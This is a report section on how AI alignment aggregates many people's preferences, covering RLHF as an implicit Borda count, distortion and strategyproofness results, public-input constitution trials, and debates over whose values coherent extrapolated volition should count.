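Nobody can extrapolate Ana's values yet, but developers already fit chatbots to the stated opinions of thousands of people. In these trials, people say which of two replies they prefer, or which principles they approve of, and nobody corrects their beliefs first or gives them ten years to think it over. When a trial goes wrong, the cause may therefore be how people were asked rather than how their answers were combined. Still, these trials are the closest thing there is to a test of the third step, and researchers can now describe some of the failures exactly.

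### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two replies, and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores replies. They then adjust the chatbot until its replies score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

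To fit the scores, they usually assume that a rater picks reply *a* over reply *b* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

where *r* is a reply's score. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time.

This is a sensible picture of one person who is mostly consistent and sometimes slips. But developers usually pool all raters' choices, and the reward model has no information about who made which. If 73% of raters always pick one reply and 27% always pick the other, the scores are the same as for a single rater who picks the first reply 73% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person these scores describe a "mythical user".

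### A voting rule that nobody chose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if raters compare every pair of replies equally often, the fitted scores rank the replies by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons each one wins. With three options, this is the points rule that broke one of Arrow's conditions.

Suppose five raters rank a blunt reply, a gentle reply and a refusal to answer. Three put the blunt reply first, then the gentle one, then the refusal. The other two put the gentle reply first, then the refusal, then the blunt one.

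| | Wins against blunt | Wins against gentle | Wins against refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gentle | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Most raters prefer the blunt reply to either alternative, but the gentle reply gets the highest score, so the chatbot learns to be gentle. The gentle reply may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But by fitting a curve to the raters' preferences, the team chose a voting rule without meaning to.

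The Borda count does not account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves most users a moment's reading but may deprive a poorer student of the chance to afford college. Even with unlimited data, no method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

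An experiment in the same paper fitted reward models to a real dataset, in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. It then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply above a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts. The model fitted to the harmlessness half did so on only 3.7%, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. The model fitted to both halves did so on 25.1%.

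The researchers then fitted a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single number, with a wide range indicating disagreement. When they judged replies by the bottom of the range, the figure fell to 13.4%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. So pooled data can show that raters disagree even if nobody recorded who they were. But judging by the bottom of the range gives objectors something close to a veto. Yudkowsky gave CEV a similar bias toward blocking, but he did so deliberately.

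### What pooling costs

Gölz and colleagues asked how much worse off pooling leaves people on average. They define a training method's distortion as the best average utility that any chatbot could provide, divided by the average utility that the method actually provides, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people might get a third of what they could have had. (The measure adds up utilities across people, so it takes a common scale for granted.)

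Everyone's utilities are set between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how reliably raters pick the reply they prefer. If β is 5, a rater who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but only 62% of the time when the gap is 0.1.

Some of the loss is unavoidable, and an example with round numbers shows why. Suppose 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With β at 5, the special reply wins this share of its comparisons:

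0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50

The other replies also win half of their comparisons with each other, because everyone is indifferent between them, so the whole dataset looks like a series of coin tosses. Yet the special reply is worth 0.2 to people on average and the others only 0.08. The comparisons barely reflect how strongly the minority feels, because even someone with a very strong preference can pick a reply at most 100% of the time.

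If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. RLHF does worse than this. Without the penalty for drifting, its distortion is above that limit but no higher than the limit squared, or 6.4 when β is 5. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β.

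The exponential case arises when raters mostly see two replies next to a popular third one and hardly ever next to each other. The fitted scores then match the comparisons with the popular reply at the expense of the one between the other two. If the original chatbot almost never produced the popular reply, the penalty prevents the trained chatbot from giving it, which leaves only the two replies with the least reliable scores.

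Instead of fitting scores, Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in the raters' comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is the lowest any method can guarantee, whatever the population and whichever pairs of replies the raters saw.

These problems don't arise with one person. If Ana compares the same replies often enough, how often she picks the one she likes less shows how strongly she prefers the other, and an AI team can work out her utilities and find her best reply. With a crowd, a 60% win might mean that everyone mildly prefers the reply or that 60% of people love it. So the third step is false if we read it strictly, because people had to discover a better method for crowds. It was not a very big discovery, though, since the proof for Nash learning fits on a page, and it builds on a voting rule that an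 economist described in 1984.

### Raters with a reason to lie

Some raters in the election between the three replies could get the result they want by lying. Suppose one of the raters who want the blunt reply claims to prefer the refusal to the gentle reply. The gentle reply's score falls from 7 to 6, which ties it with the blunt reply. If two of them do this, the blunt reply wins by 6 to 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out this incentive to lie in 2023, and it is an old complaint about Borda counts.

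Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the incentive. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study training methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then add them up. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Suppose that Ana cares only about how short a reply is and Ben only about how detailed it is. There are two possible replies:

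| | Brevity | Detail | Total if both are honest | Total if Ana lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced reply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Terse reply | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ana and Ben are both honest, training picks the balanced reply and each of them gets 0.5. If Ana pretends to hate detail as much as she likes brevity, the balanced reply appears to be worth nothing to her, and that reply's total drops to 0.5. Training then picks the terse reply, so Ana gets 0.75 and Ben gets nothing. A similar lie works against a method that protects the worst-off rater. In the worst case, a single liar among any number of raters can ruin the result for nearly everyone by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about but that comes with what the liar wants.

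Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, no strategyproof method, meaning one where raters can't gain by lying, can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favorite reply that is worthless to the other nine, and all ten like an eleventh reply almost as much as their own favorite. The eleventh reply is clearly the best choice. But an older theorem about voting implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must follow one particular person's preferences, unless it only ever chooses between two fixed options. Such a rule would pick that person's favorite, and the other nine raters would get nothing.

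As a solution, they propose a method that estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of a reply, then uses the median, or middle, weight instead of the average. If five raters give brevity weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, both the median and the average are 1. If the last rater claims 300 instead of 3, the average jumps to 60.4 but the median is still 1. As raters supply more comparisons, the gain from lying shrinks toward zero, and if there are also enough raters, the result approaches the best possible one. The guarantee assumes that the chatbot can adjust every feature independently of the others, which is doubtful even for brevity and detail.

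Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring result about ordinary RLHF. They consider a chatbot that chooses between two replies with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply, rather than searching for the highest-scoring reply. Under certain assumptions, it affects people on average exactly as if it picked a rater at random for each question and gave that rater's answer. If raters also never make mistakes, none of them gains by lying, because a rater's answer matters only when that rater is picked, and lying then produces the reply the rater likes less.

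This is the random dictator from Cederborg's thought experiment, but with lower stakes, because the lottery only determines a chatbot's replies. If one rater in a hundred is unpleasant, about one reply in a hundred will be bad. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but hardly for a single, irreversible decision.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also worked out how several methods would affect real people, using human choices about donated kidneys, charitable food, trolley problems and chatbot replies. Some of the 2,387 people who rated chatbot replies ended up worse off than if a system had picked replies at random. This happened under RLHF, under the random-rater method and even when the system maximized total welfare. Setting a minimum that nobody may fall below removes this harm but lowers average welfare, and protecting a small number of raters accounts for most of the drop. Someone has to set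 that minimum and decide how much each rater counts, though under RLHF whoever recruits the raters has already made the second decision. The researchers identify both choices but don't make them, writing that "who should make them is a governance question that we do not address".

### If an AI could read values directly

Ana has almost no reason to lie to an AI that serves only her, because it aims at whatever she reports and an honest report gets her the most. If the AI also serves Ben and his wishes conflict with hers, she can gain by exaggerating, because she then gets more of what she wants at his expense. She may still lie to an AI that serves only her if it acts on her *extrapolated* values, since it might do things she objects to today. For example, if she is devout and suspects that a wiser Ana would lose her faith, she may hide her doubts.

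Theorems about incentives don't settle how often raters lie in practice. Someone paid to compare hundreds of replies about recipes presumably doesn't bother to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand the rule, and several proposals try to reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that can draw out truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a system in which honest raters gain more influence or more money over time. But a payment has to be worth more to the rater than lying, so a few dollars might keep Ben honest about a chatbot's tone but not about who gets the lake.

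An AI that could read values directly from people's minds would not have to rely on what they say. It would also learn how strongly each person feels, so the loss that Gölz and colleagues measured would disappear if those feelings could be put on a common scale. And it would not mistake careless answers for values, which may be a serious problem with current data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about, or made up a preference on the spot. It reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data changed the majority's judgment of what was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

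So applying the one-person solution to each person separately would fix much of what goes wrong when developers pool raters' judgments today. This counts in favor of solving the one-person problem first, and makes the RLHF results weaker evidence against the third step than they look. Someone would still have to choose the raters and set the weights, the minimum and the penalty for drifting.

Direct reading would not entirely end strategic behavior either, because people who knew a scan was coming could try to change what they want beforehand. A movement could train its members to care fiercely about one issue, and the scan would then read their values accurately. People could also have more children or campaign over who gets scanned. These strategies are slower and more expensive than lying on a survey, but people would have plenty of reason to try them if an AI were going to decide everyone's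 future.

### Asking the public for principles

Other trials ask people what rules an AI should follow, instead of which reply they like. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles replaces part of the raters' work. In 2023 it tried the method with principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment. According to *C3AI* (2025), the team invited people to propose guidelines and vote on them, used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote these by hand as principles, and then trained and tested a model on the result.

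According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own list, or better, so public input need not make a chatbot worse. The same source notes that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose would govern everyone else. Huang and colleagues record that four of the researchers did the rewriting together, so the public's statements passed through four people before the model was trained on them. *C3AI* points out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle on its list, so people may agree on a principle without getting the behavior they pictured when they voted for it.

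The Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit, ran an OpenAI-funded trial in 2023 with 500 people chosen to represent the US population. The institute asked them what a chatbot should do in difficult conversations, such as one with a user seeking advice about an abortion. It collected the values they thought should guide the chatbot's reply and their judgments of which values were wiser, then combined these into what it calls a moral graph. It reported that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for the chatbot even though they disagreed about abortion. It also reported that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained substantial respect for people on the other side.

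This trial came closer to extrapolation than the others because it asked people which value is wiser, so they had to consider what better judgment than their own might look like. They still had to answer using their current judgment.

Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for agreement on the political questions themselves. Their Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, takes the written opinions of a small group and drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and applies a voting rule to those predictions. The members then criticize the winning draft, and the system revises it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. This is a modest working version of the delegates in Bostrom's parliament, because the predicted rankings stand in for each member's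 vote. But the result is only a statement, and a member gives up nothing by endorsing a well-written paragraph about immigration, whatever border policy follows.

The largest AI companies have continued this work. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that the company had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

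According to a summary of the August work on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred some, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. A company is entitled to do that with its own product, but it makes the exercise a consultation, since the people who answered could only influence OpenAI's decisions. High agreement with a document the company has already written is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who react to a draft might have written something quite different from scratch.

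In all these trials, a small team chose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Better software doesn't remove the need for those choices. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, are about as optimistic as anyone on this subject. They want to measure the "will of humanity", meaning every person's considered judgments about all possible futures, and align powerful institutions and AI systems with it. But they concede that any single decision requires a rule for combining those judgments, and they take no firm position on which rule is right.

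### When the answer is binding

The trials suggest that people who disagree bitterly about an issue can often agree on general statements about how an AI should treat it, and that a few hundred or a few thousand participants are enough to find those statements. This supports the view that the political part of alignment is small, at least for a chatbot that talks to people one at a time, because it can speak differently to different users and its makers can revise it a month later.

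It is much less clear what would happen if the stakes were high. Republicans and Democrats agreed on how to talk to a woman who is considering an abortion, but they weren't asked to agree on whether she may have one, and they didn't. Ana, Ben and Cy could probably all endorse the principle that an AI should "respect both nature and people's livelihoods", but they wouldn't know what it meant in practice until the AI decided whether to start the pumps.

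People may also have answered honestly because little was at stake. Nobody in these trials stood to lose a farm, so participants had little reason to exaggerate, pack the sample with friends or walk out. If the result were going to bind everybody for good, Ana's lie about detail, and larger lies of the same kind, would become worth telling. To test this, researchers would have to let some participants lose something they cared about and then see whether they accepted the result.

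## Deciding whose values count, and how much

In the chatbot trials, a small team chose whom to ask before anyone answered. Someone would have to make the same choice for an AI that served everybody's extrapolated values, with far more at stake. Arbital uses the term "extrapolation base" for the people, or other beings, whose values the AI extrapolates and counts. Under step 4 of the argument, people would have to agree on this base after the engineers have finished.

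The choice matters at least as much as the choice of scale did. The totals below use the neighbours' original values and vary only who counts:

| Who counts | Wild | Boats | Drained | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | Wild |
| The three neighbours equally | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1 | Boats |
| The neighbours, with Ben counted twice | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | Drained |
| The neighbours and a future farmer who shares Ben's values | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | Drained |
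| The neighbours and the lake's herons | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1 | Wild |

The herons count here as one party that values a wild lake at 1 and both alternatives at 0. Doubling Ben's weight because he owns the pumps has the same effect as counting an unborn farmer who agrees with him, though people would defend the two choices on different grounds.

The main candidates for the base, with the case for each, are:

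- **One trusted person.** The AI has nothing to combine, and someone who cares about others can ask it to serve them too.
- **The developers.** They did the work, and it seems unfair to make them run a machine whose results they would hate.
- **All living humans.** They will have to live with the result, and counting all of them leaves nobody with a special grievance.
- **Past and future people.** Being dead or unborn doesn't obviously make someone's hopes for the world worthless.
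- **Animals.** Many of them can suffer, and they can't escape what an AI does to lakes and forests.
- **All sapient beings, wherever they are.** If a mind can reason, belonging to another species looks like an arbitrary ground for ignoring it.

### One trusted person

The one-person option would save the four-step argument if it worked. Suppose everybody trusts Ana. The AI extrapolates her values, and because she cares about Ben and Cy, she asks it to serve them as well. Every open question about combining people's values, such as how to compare Ben's gain with Cy's loss, then becomes a question about what Ana would think fair, which step 1 already covers. A country could choose this person by existing methods, for instance by having the AI serve the elected president and requiring the legislature to approve each action.

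Arbital's article sets out a similar argument that the developers seem to lose nothing by starting with their own volitions, though it doesn't accept this conclusion. According to the argument, if extrapolating everyone's volitions is a good idea, extrapolating the developers' volitions will reveal this and lead to it. If it is a bad idea, the developers will be glad they didn't make it permanent.

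How well this works depends on how much the chosen person cares about the others. Suppose Ana's AI counts each neighbour's utility at a fraction *c* of her own, so *c* is 0 if she is completely selfish and 1 if she cares about each neighbour as much as herself. She then values a wild lake at 1 + 0.3*c* and boats at 0.4 + 1.2*c*, so she prefers boats only if *c* is above two thirds. If the neighbours trust Ben instead, he gives up his farmland only if his *c* is above 0.57. If *c* is 1, all three would choose boats, so it doesn't matter whom they trust. If *c* is one half, which is generous by ordinary standards, Ana would keep the lake wild, Ben would drain it and Cy would open it to boats.

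Selfishness matters less when a decision affects more people. If a million strangers would each lose as much as Ana gains, she only has to value each of them slightly more than a millionth as much as herself to give up that gain. On the largest decisions, ordinary kindness might therefore outweigh her private interests, but it would not outweigh her opinions about what is good for people. If she is devout and loves Ben, she may want the AI to bring him to her faith, and loving him more would make her want it more. For the AI to serve everyone, she has to want it to serve other people's own values, which many kind people don't want.

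Ana would also have to stay kind when extrapolated. People would choose her for what she is like now, but the AI would act on what she would become. She might stop being kind, like Carlsmith's altruist, who could read one novel and end up an egoist. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better than they are, but he called his own grounds for this "worthless reasoning". If the AI relied on one person, nobody else could make up for a bad choice. If 80% of people would stay kind however far the AI extrapolated them, a vote among everyone would probably go well, while one person picked at random would fail one time in five. If only 20% would stay kind, the possibility that worried Yudkowsky, the vote would probably go badly and a carefully chosen individual might be safer.

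Samantha Atkins suggested to Yudkowsky in 2004 that the most desirable volition might belong to a rare individual or group, whom everyone else would agree with if they became wise enough. He replied that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into a search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the best people weren't good enough without the AI extrapolating them, he saw no reason not to extrapolate everyone. If extrapolating humanity failed, he thought the programmers might start from an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism. Whoever designed that person would also have to decide what counts as altruism.

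Even if Ana is as kind as her supporters think, Ben can agree with all of this and still propose himself.

### Advice with the names removed

Yudkowsky's answer to Ben is to ask him for advice and cross out his name. He imagines Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world, and asks a third party whether an AI programmer should listen to Dennis. The third party can't reply "no, give it to me", because the programmer deletes the adviser's name from the advice before reading it. The advice therefore has to be a general policy such as "serve everyone", which still makes sense without the adviser's name, unlike "serve Ben".

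However, advice that names no one can still favor particular people by describing them. Ben can advise the programmer to count people in proportion to the land they own, a general policy that happens to suit him. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about rival programmers is a stronger test, because the advice must also persuade someone who wants the opposite outcome.

He imagines that al-Qaeda is building a superintelligence. Its programmers are brilliant and keep all their usual morals, but they are cautious and fear that their own mistakes might spoil the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice would stop even an atheistic American Jew from ruining everything if he were building the machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would never do it. The programmers need advice that he would accept and that would save him from errors he can't see. They should then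 follow it themselves, because they may have made such errors too.

Yudkowsky thinks the terrorists would tell him to extrapolate his present self rather than trust it. Since they can't get him to include only Muslims, they would tell him to include the whole world. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would want him to extrapolate people far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam. Yudkowsky in turn asks what he would tell the terrorists to do, and follows that advice himself.

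This rules out Ben's land rule, because a rival who owns no land would never accept it. But it works only among people who are afraid of being wrong. Yudkowsky sets aside projects that simply want to take over the world and projects that lack this caution, and says he doesn't know whether the rest would still have anything to fight over. Their agreement would also be partly spurious in Mongin's sense, since the terrorists expect extrapolation to lead to Islam and Yudkowsky doesn't. The thought experiment also doesn't determine how wide the base should be. Two rivals could advise each other to count all living humans, but they could equally well agree to count chimpanzees.

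Arbital's article approaches the same problem by imagining that the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their values directly, they would have chosen glorious death in battle, and everyone since would have been bound by that choice. People today may be no wiser. Someone who proposes "liberal democratic values" instead would probably want to adjust the definition after further discussion, and would not want to be stuck with the first draft a million years later. According to the article, the Greeks could have avoided ruining the future by having the machine extrapolate their volitions.

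That is a good argument for extrapolating people's values, but it is less helpful for deciding whose values to extrapolate. A team of free Athenian men could have accepted it and still extrapolated only the values of free Athenian men. They might or might not have discovered that slavery was wrong. Including the slaves would have been safer, because they already knew slavery was wrong.

### Why everyone alive?

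Arbital's case for counting all living humans relies on a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The article gives the analogy of two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. One is sure it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other is sure it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI to assume the other's figure, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy no one. But they could agree to program the AI with good methods of inference and let it find out. The article notes that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

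The same goes for Alice and Bob, who expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree. Alice can't win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn by saying that justice requires the AI to follow hers. She would have to convince them that her volition is closer to theirs than Bob's is. Once they are comparing volitions, they might as well extrapolate everyone's.

People have also asked why the base should not extend beyond humanity, for example to animals. The article argues that humans may be wrong to think animals matter morally, and that if humans are right, their extrapolated volitions will protect animals anyway. It adds that the animals' own extrapolated volitions might be horrifying, and that animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which existing animals rule as god-emperors over other animals that suffer.

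The article admits that both arguments would also justify leaving out everyone except the developers, so it needs a reason for excluding animals that doesn't also exclude most of humanity. Its reason is that animals aren't supporting the project, allowing it to go ahead, or getting angry at people who want to take over the world. It says much the same about other sapient beings in the universe, who aren't here to protest and some of whose volitions might be as alien as a parasitic wasp's. It also applies this reasoning to the dead, such as Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, who can't complain that nobody extrapolated his volition.

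People's ability to protest is mainly a reason to fear them, and only incidentally a reason to treat them fairly. It also doesn't support the article's boundary, which includes small children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and frozen patients awaiting revival, none of whom can protest. The article says that ignoring powerless living people would be more of a jerk thing to do than ignoring the dead, that they will be present in the future, and that their relatives might take offence. But a young chimpanzee will also be present in the future, and some people would take offence on its behalf. The article seems to rely mostly on its remaining reason, which is that "everyone alive" keeps the boundary simple.

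Animals left out of the base can still be protected. Ana can protect the herons as the vegans protected animals in the parliament. The article argues that it is fair to make her spend influence on this, since other people may not care about herons and programmers have no particular reason to side with her. But she then has less influence over everything else, and the herons' safety depends on somebody like Ana living nearby. Another possibility is to protect animals' interests without giving them votes. An AI can know that a heron needs shallow water and fish without knowing what the heron would want after centuries of reflection.

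Future people are a harder case because there may be so many of them. Yudkowsky mentions trillions, quadrillions or octillions of lives, which seem to outweigh the billions alive today. He still thinks at least some of the key decisions rightfully belong to the living, who "carry the seed complexity" from which later generations will grow. He expects living people's volitions to include concern for their descendants. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that such concern reaches far enough, since people tend to care less about the distant future. He would rather protect future people on the grounds that they matter in their own right.

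Giving future residents votes is circular, though, because the AI would have to consult them before making the decision that determines who they will be. If the AI drains the lake, the people who live there in a hundred years will be farmers who are glad it did. If it keeps the lake wild, they will be people who moved there for the birds.

### Other people's obvious choices

A commenter on Arbital's article doubts that "everyone alive, with equal weight" stands out. He lists people who each find a different answer natural. One wants to include every creature whose values an AI can plausibly extrapolate. A rich person wants weights to follow people's current influence in the world. An old-fashioned person wants to count all humans who have ever lived, and a person with many children wants to count future generations. The commenter thinks none of these answers stands out so clearly that nobody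 could argue for another.

He also asks what he should do if he became dictator of the world tomorrow and didn't want to be a jerk. He could divide all resources equally among living people or leave everything as it was. People would justifiably object to either, and he doesn't think there is a simple answer about which is right. Counting everyone equally resembles dividing resources equally, and it would take influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, which he objected to in his argument about bargaining power.

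Giving equal weight to every living person still seems easier to defend than the alternatives. It is simple to state, and nobody has to value anyone's land or guess how many grandchildren they will have. But people may still not agree to it. For example, countries that hold one-person-one-vote elections at home also belong to the United Nations, whose General Assembly gives each country one vote regardless of population.

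The commenter's objection shows that Arbital's rule against being a jerk is meant both to be fair and to stop people from fighting over the AI. Ben's pumps matter for preventing a fight but not for fairness. Whoever chooses the weights has to decide how much fairness to give up for peace, and how much they need to give up depends on what the powerful could do if they refused.

### Fair principles and actual consent

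Gabriel thinks people can make progress without deciding whose values are correct. In his view, discovering the true moral theory would not solve the problem, because reasonable people would still disagree and there would be no reliable way to convince them. A developer who built the theory into a powerful AI would be imposing it on them. He proposes looking for principles that people with different beliefs can all regard as fair. He describes the problem of alignment as "political not metaphysical", meaning that people need principles for living together under AI that they can accept without sharing a religion or a philosophy. In this report's terms, choosing such principles is still mostly a normative problem.

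He considers three ways to find them. One is to start from what people already agree on, such as human rights, which some accept because they think life is sacred and others because rights prevent harm. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but give an AI little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to food, health care and education give more guidance but have less support. A review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed on what these meant. The largest share of the codes came from companies, and people in Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

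Another way is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or even their own moral beliefs. This resembles Yudkowsky's deleted names, but Rawls removes the self-knowledge before people give their advice, which also stops Ben from recommending his land rule. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would choose safe AI, probably with opportunities for human control. More tentatively, he thinks they might insist that it benefit the worst off, which on a global scale would mean the world's poorest people. But someone still has to decide who is behind the veil, because Ana will choose differently if she might turn out to be a heron.

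The remaining way is to combine people's views, either by adding up their preferences or through voting and public debate. Gabriel is doubtful about adding up preferences, partly because of Arrow's theorem and partly because maximizing a total ignores how fairly the benefits are distributed. He is more hopeful about democracy, though he asks whether the voters should be individuals or states. His argument for voting is that it can make a decision legitimate as well as justified. A decision is justified if there are good enough reasons for it, and legitimate, in his sense, if people have actually endorsed it. Their endorsement makes the decision binding on them in a way that good reasons alone would not.

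Suppose the AI extrapolates all three neighbours and finds the fairest possible plan for the lake. The plan is justified, but only Ben's extrapolated self agreed to it, and Ben may not recognize that self. Yudkowsky would side with Ben in the ordinary human case. He thinks the matter is settled if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow a person's volition while that person protested. He treats AI differently because humans are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering. That seems right if the AI is as good as he hopes, but Ben can't check whether it is, so he can't tell it apart from the politician.

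An AI team could instead get Ben's consent to the procedure before running it. His consent would give the result some legitimacy that extrapolation cannot supply. Because this legitimacy depends on actual consent, living adults are the only candidates on the list who can provide it themselves. The team can protect the interests of infants, herons and people born in 2200, but someone else has to accept the arrangement on their behalf.

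### Alignment as a matter of governance

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this kind of question never goes away. He uses the principal-agent framework from economics, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who may do something else. He says things can go wrong with AI along three axes: the system's formal objective may not match what the principal wants, the principal may not be able to see or check what the system is doing, and there may be many principals who want different things.

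He divides these principals into two overlapping groups, shareholders and stakeholders. His shareholders include anyone directly involved in making, running or profiting from the system, even regulators and users. Stakeholders are the people it affects. He gives the example of predictive policing software, which is supposed to reduce crime but learns from records of past arrests. The police have made more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrolled most heavily, so the software sends them back there, and they make more arrests. Residents of those neighbourhoods are stakeholders, but they have the least power to correct the software.

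A system can therefore be well aligned with its shareholders but badly aligned with its stakeholders, and LaCroix thinks it makes no sense to call a sufficiently complex system aligned without saying for whom. He expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had one narrow goal and few people had a direct stake in it. He concludes that alignment is a continuing task for institutions, which have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

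This supports the four-step argument only in part. A one-person solution would remove the mismatch between the objective and what Ana wants, and if she could trust it completely, she would not need to watch it. The conflict among the principals would remain, which is what people mean when they say the rest is politics. But Ben still couldn't see what Ana's AI is doing. If the developers announced that their AI had extrapolated everyone's values equally, he would have to take their word for it. LaCroix makes a related point about proposals to settle alignment by a fair procedure. People may agree on the procedure and still lack the information to tell whether anyone followed it. Giving them that information takes auditors and laws, but also tools that let an outsider inspect an AI, and building those tools is a technical problem.

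His argument that no AI can align with "the values of humanity" is less convincing. He reasons that the more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until almost none are left. That is true of people's present preferences, but CEV looks for agreement only among their extrapolated ones. His claim that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle has a similar weakness, because it relies heavily on the imperfect proxies that developers use today. His argument about inspection would remain even if developers replaced those proxies with perfect ones.

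### Whether the choice can wait

Gabriel calls the view that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values people like later the "simple thesis". People who hold it often assume that the philosophical questions can wait too. He doubts the thesis because the way engineers build an AI may limit which values it can hold. His example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This method suits moral theories that tell people to maximize something, such as utilitarianism. It is much less clear how to make such a system respect rights, since a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would produce a higher total. Theories that require an agent to weigh reasons looked even harder to implement in 2020, though today's chatbots discuss reasons fluently enough to weaken that example.

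A defender of the four steps can reply that step 1 already rules this out. An AI that faithfully serves anyone must be able to serve someone who believes in rights, so it can't be limited to maximizing theories. This is correct, but it makes step 1 harder than it looked. A laboratory might test its method on a few people who think like utilitarians and announce a one-person solution that would fail for everyone else.

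Gabriel also considers methods that learn values from people instead of relying on developers to write them in. An AI might imitate a moral expert, or infer what people care about from records of their behaviour. Someone must then choose the expert, or decide whether to include records of people who are plainly unethical. Choosing the training data therefore involves choosing whose values count, as it does when developers recruit raters for a chatbot.

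The base affects the design in other ways too. A method that extrapolates adults well might not work for a baby or a heron, and engineers would then need a different method to include them. Unlike an AI for its developers alone, an AI for all living humans also needs some way to learn about people who have never used a computer.

There is a good case for leaving some of the choice open. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same. Arbital's proposal is to start with living humans and let their extrapolated volitions add animals or the dead if that turned out to be right. But anyone left out at the start has no vote on whether to be included. Starting with too few people is therefore riskier than the developers' argument for beginning with themselves made it seem.

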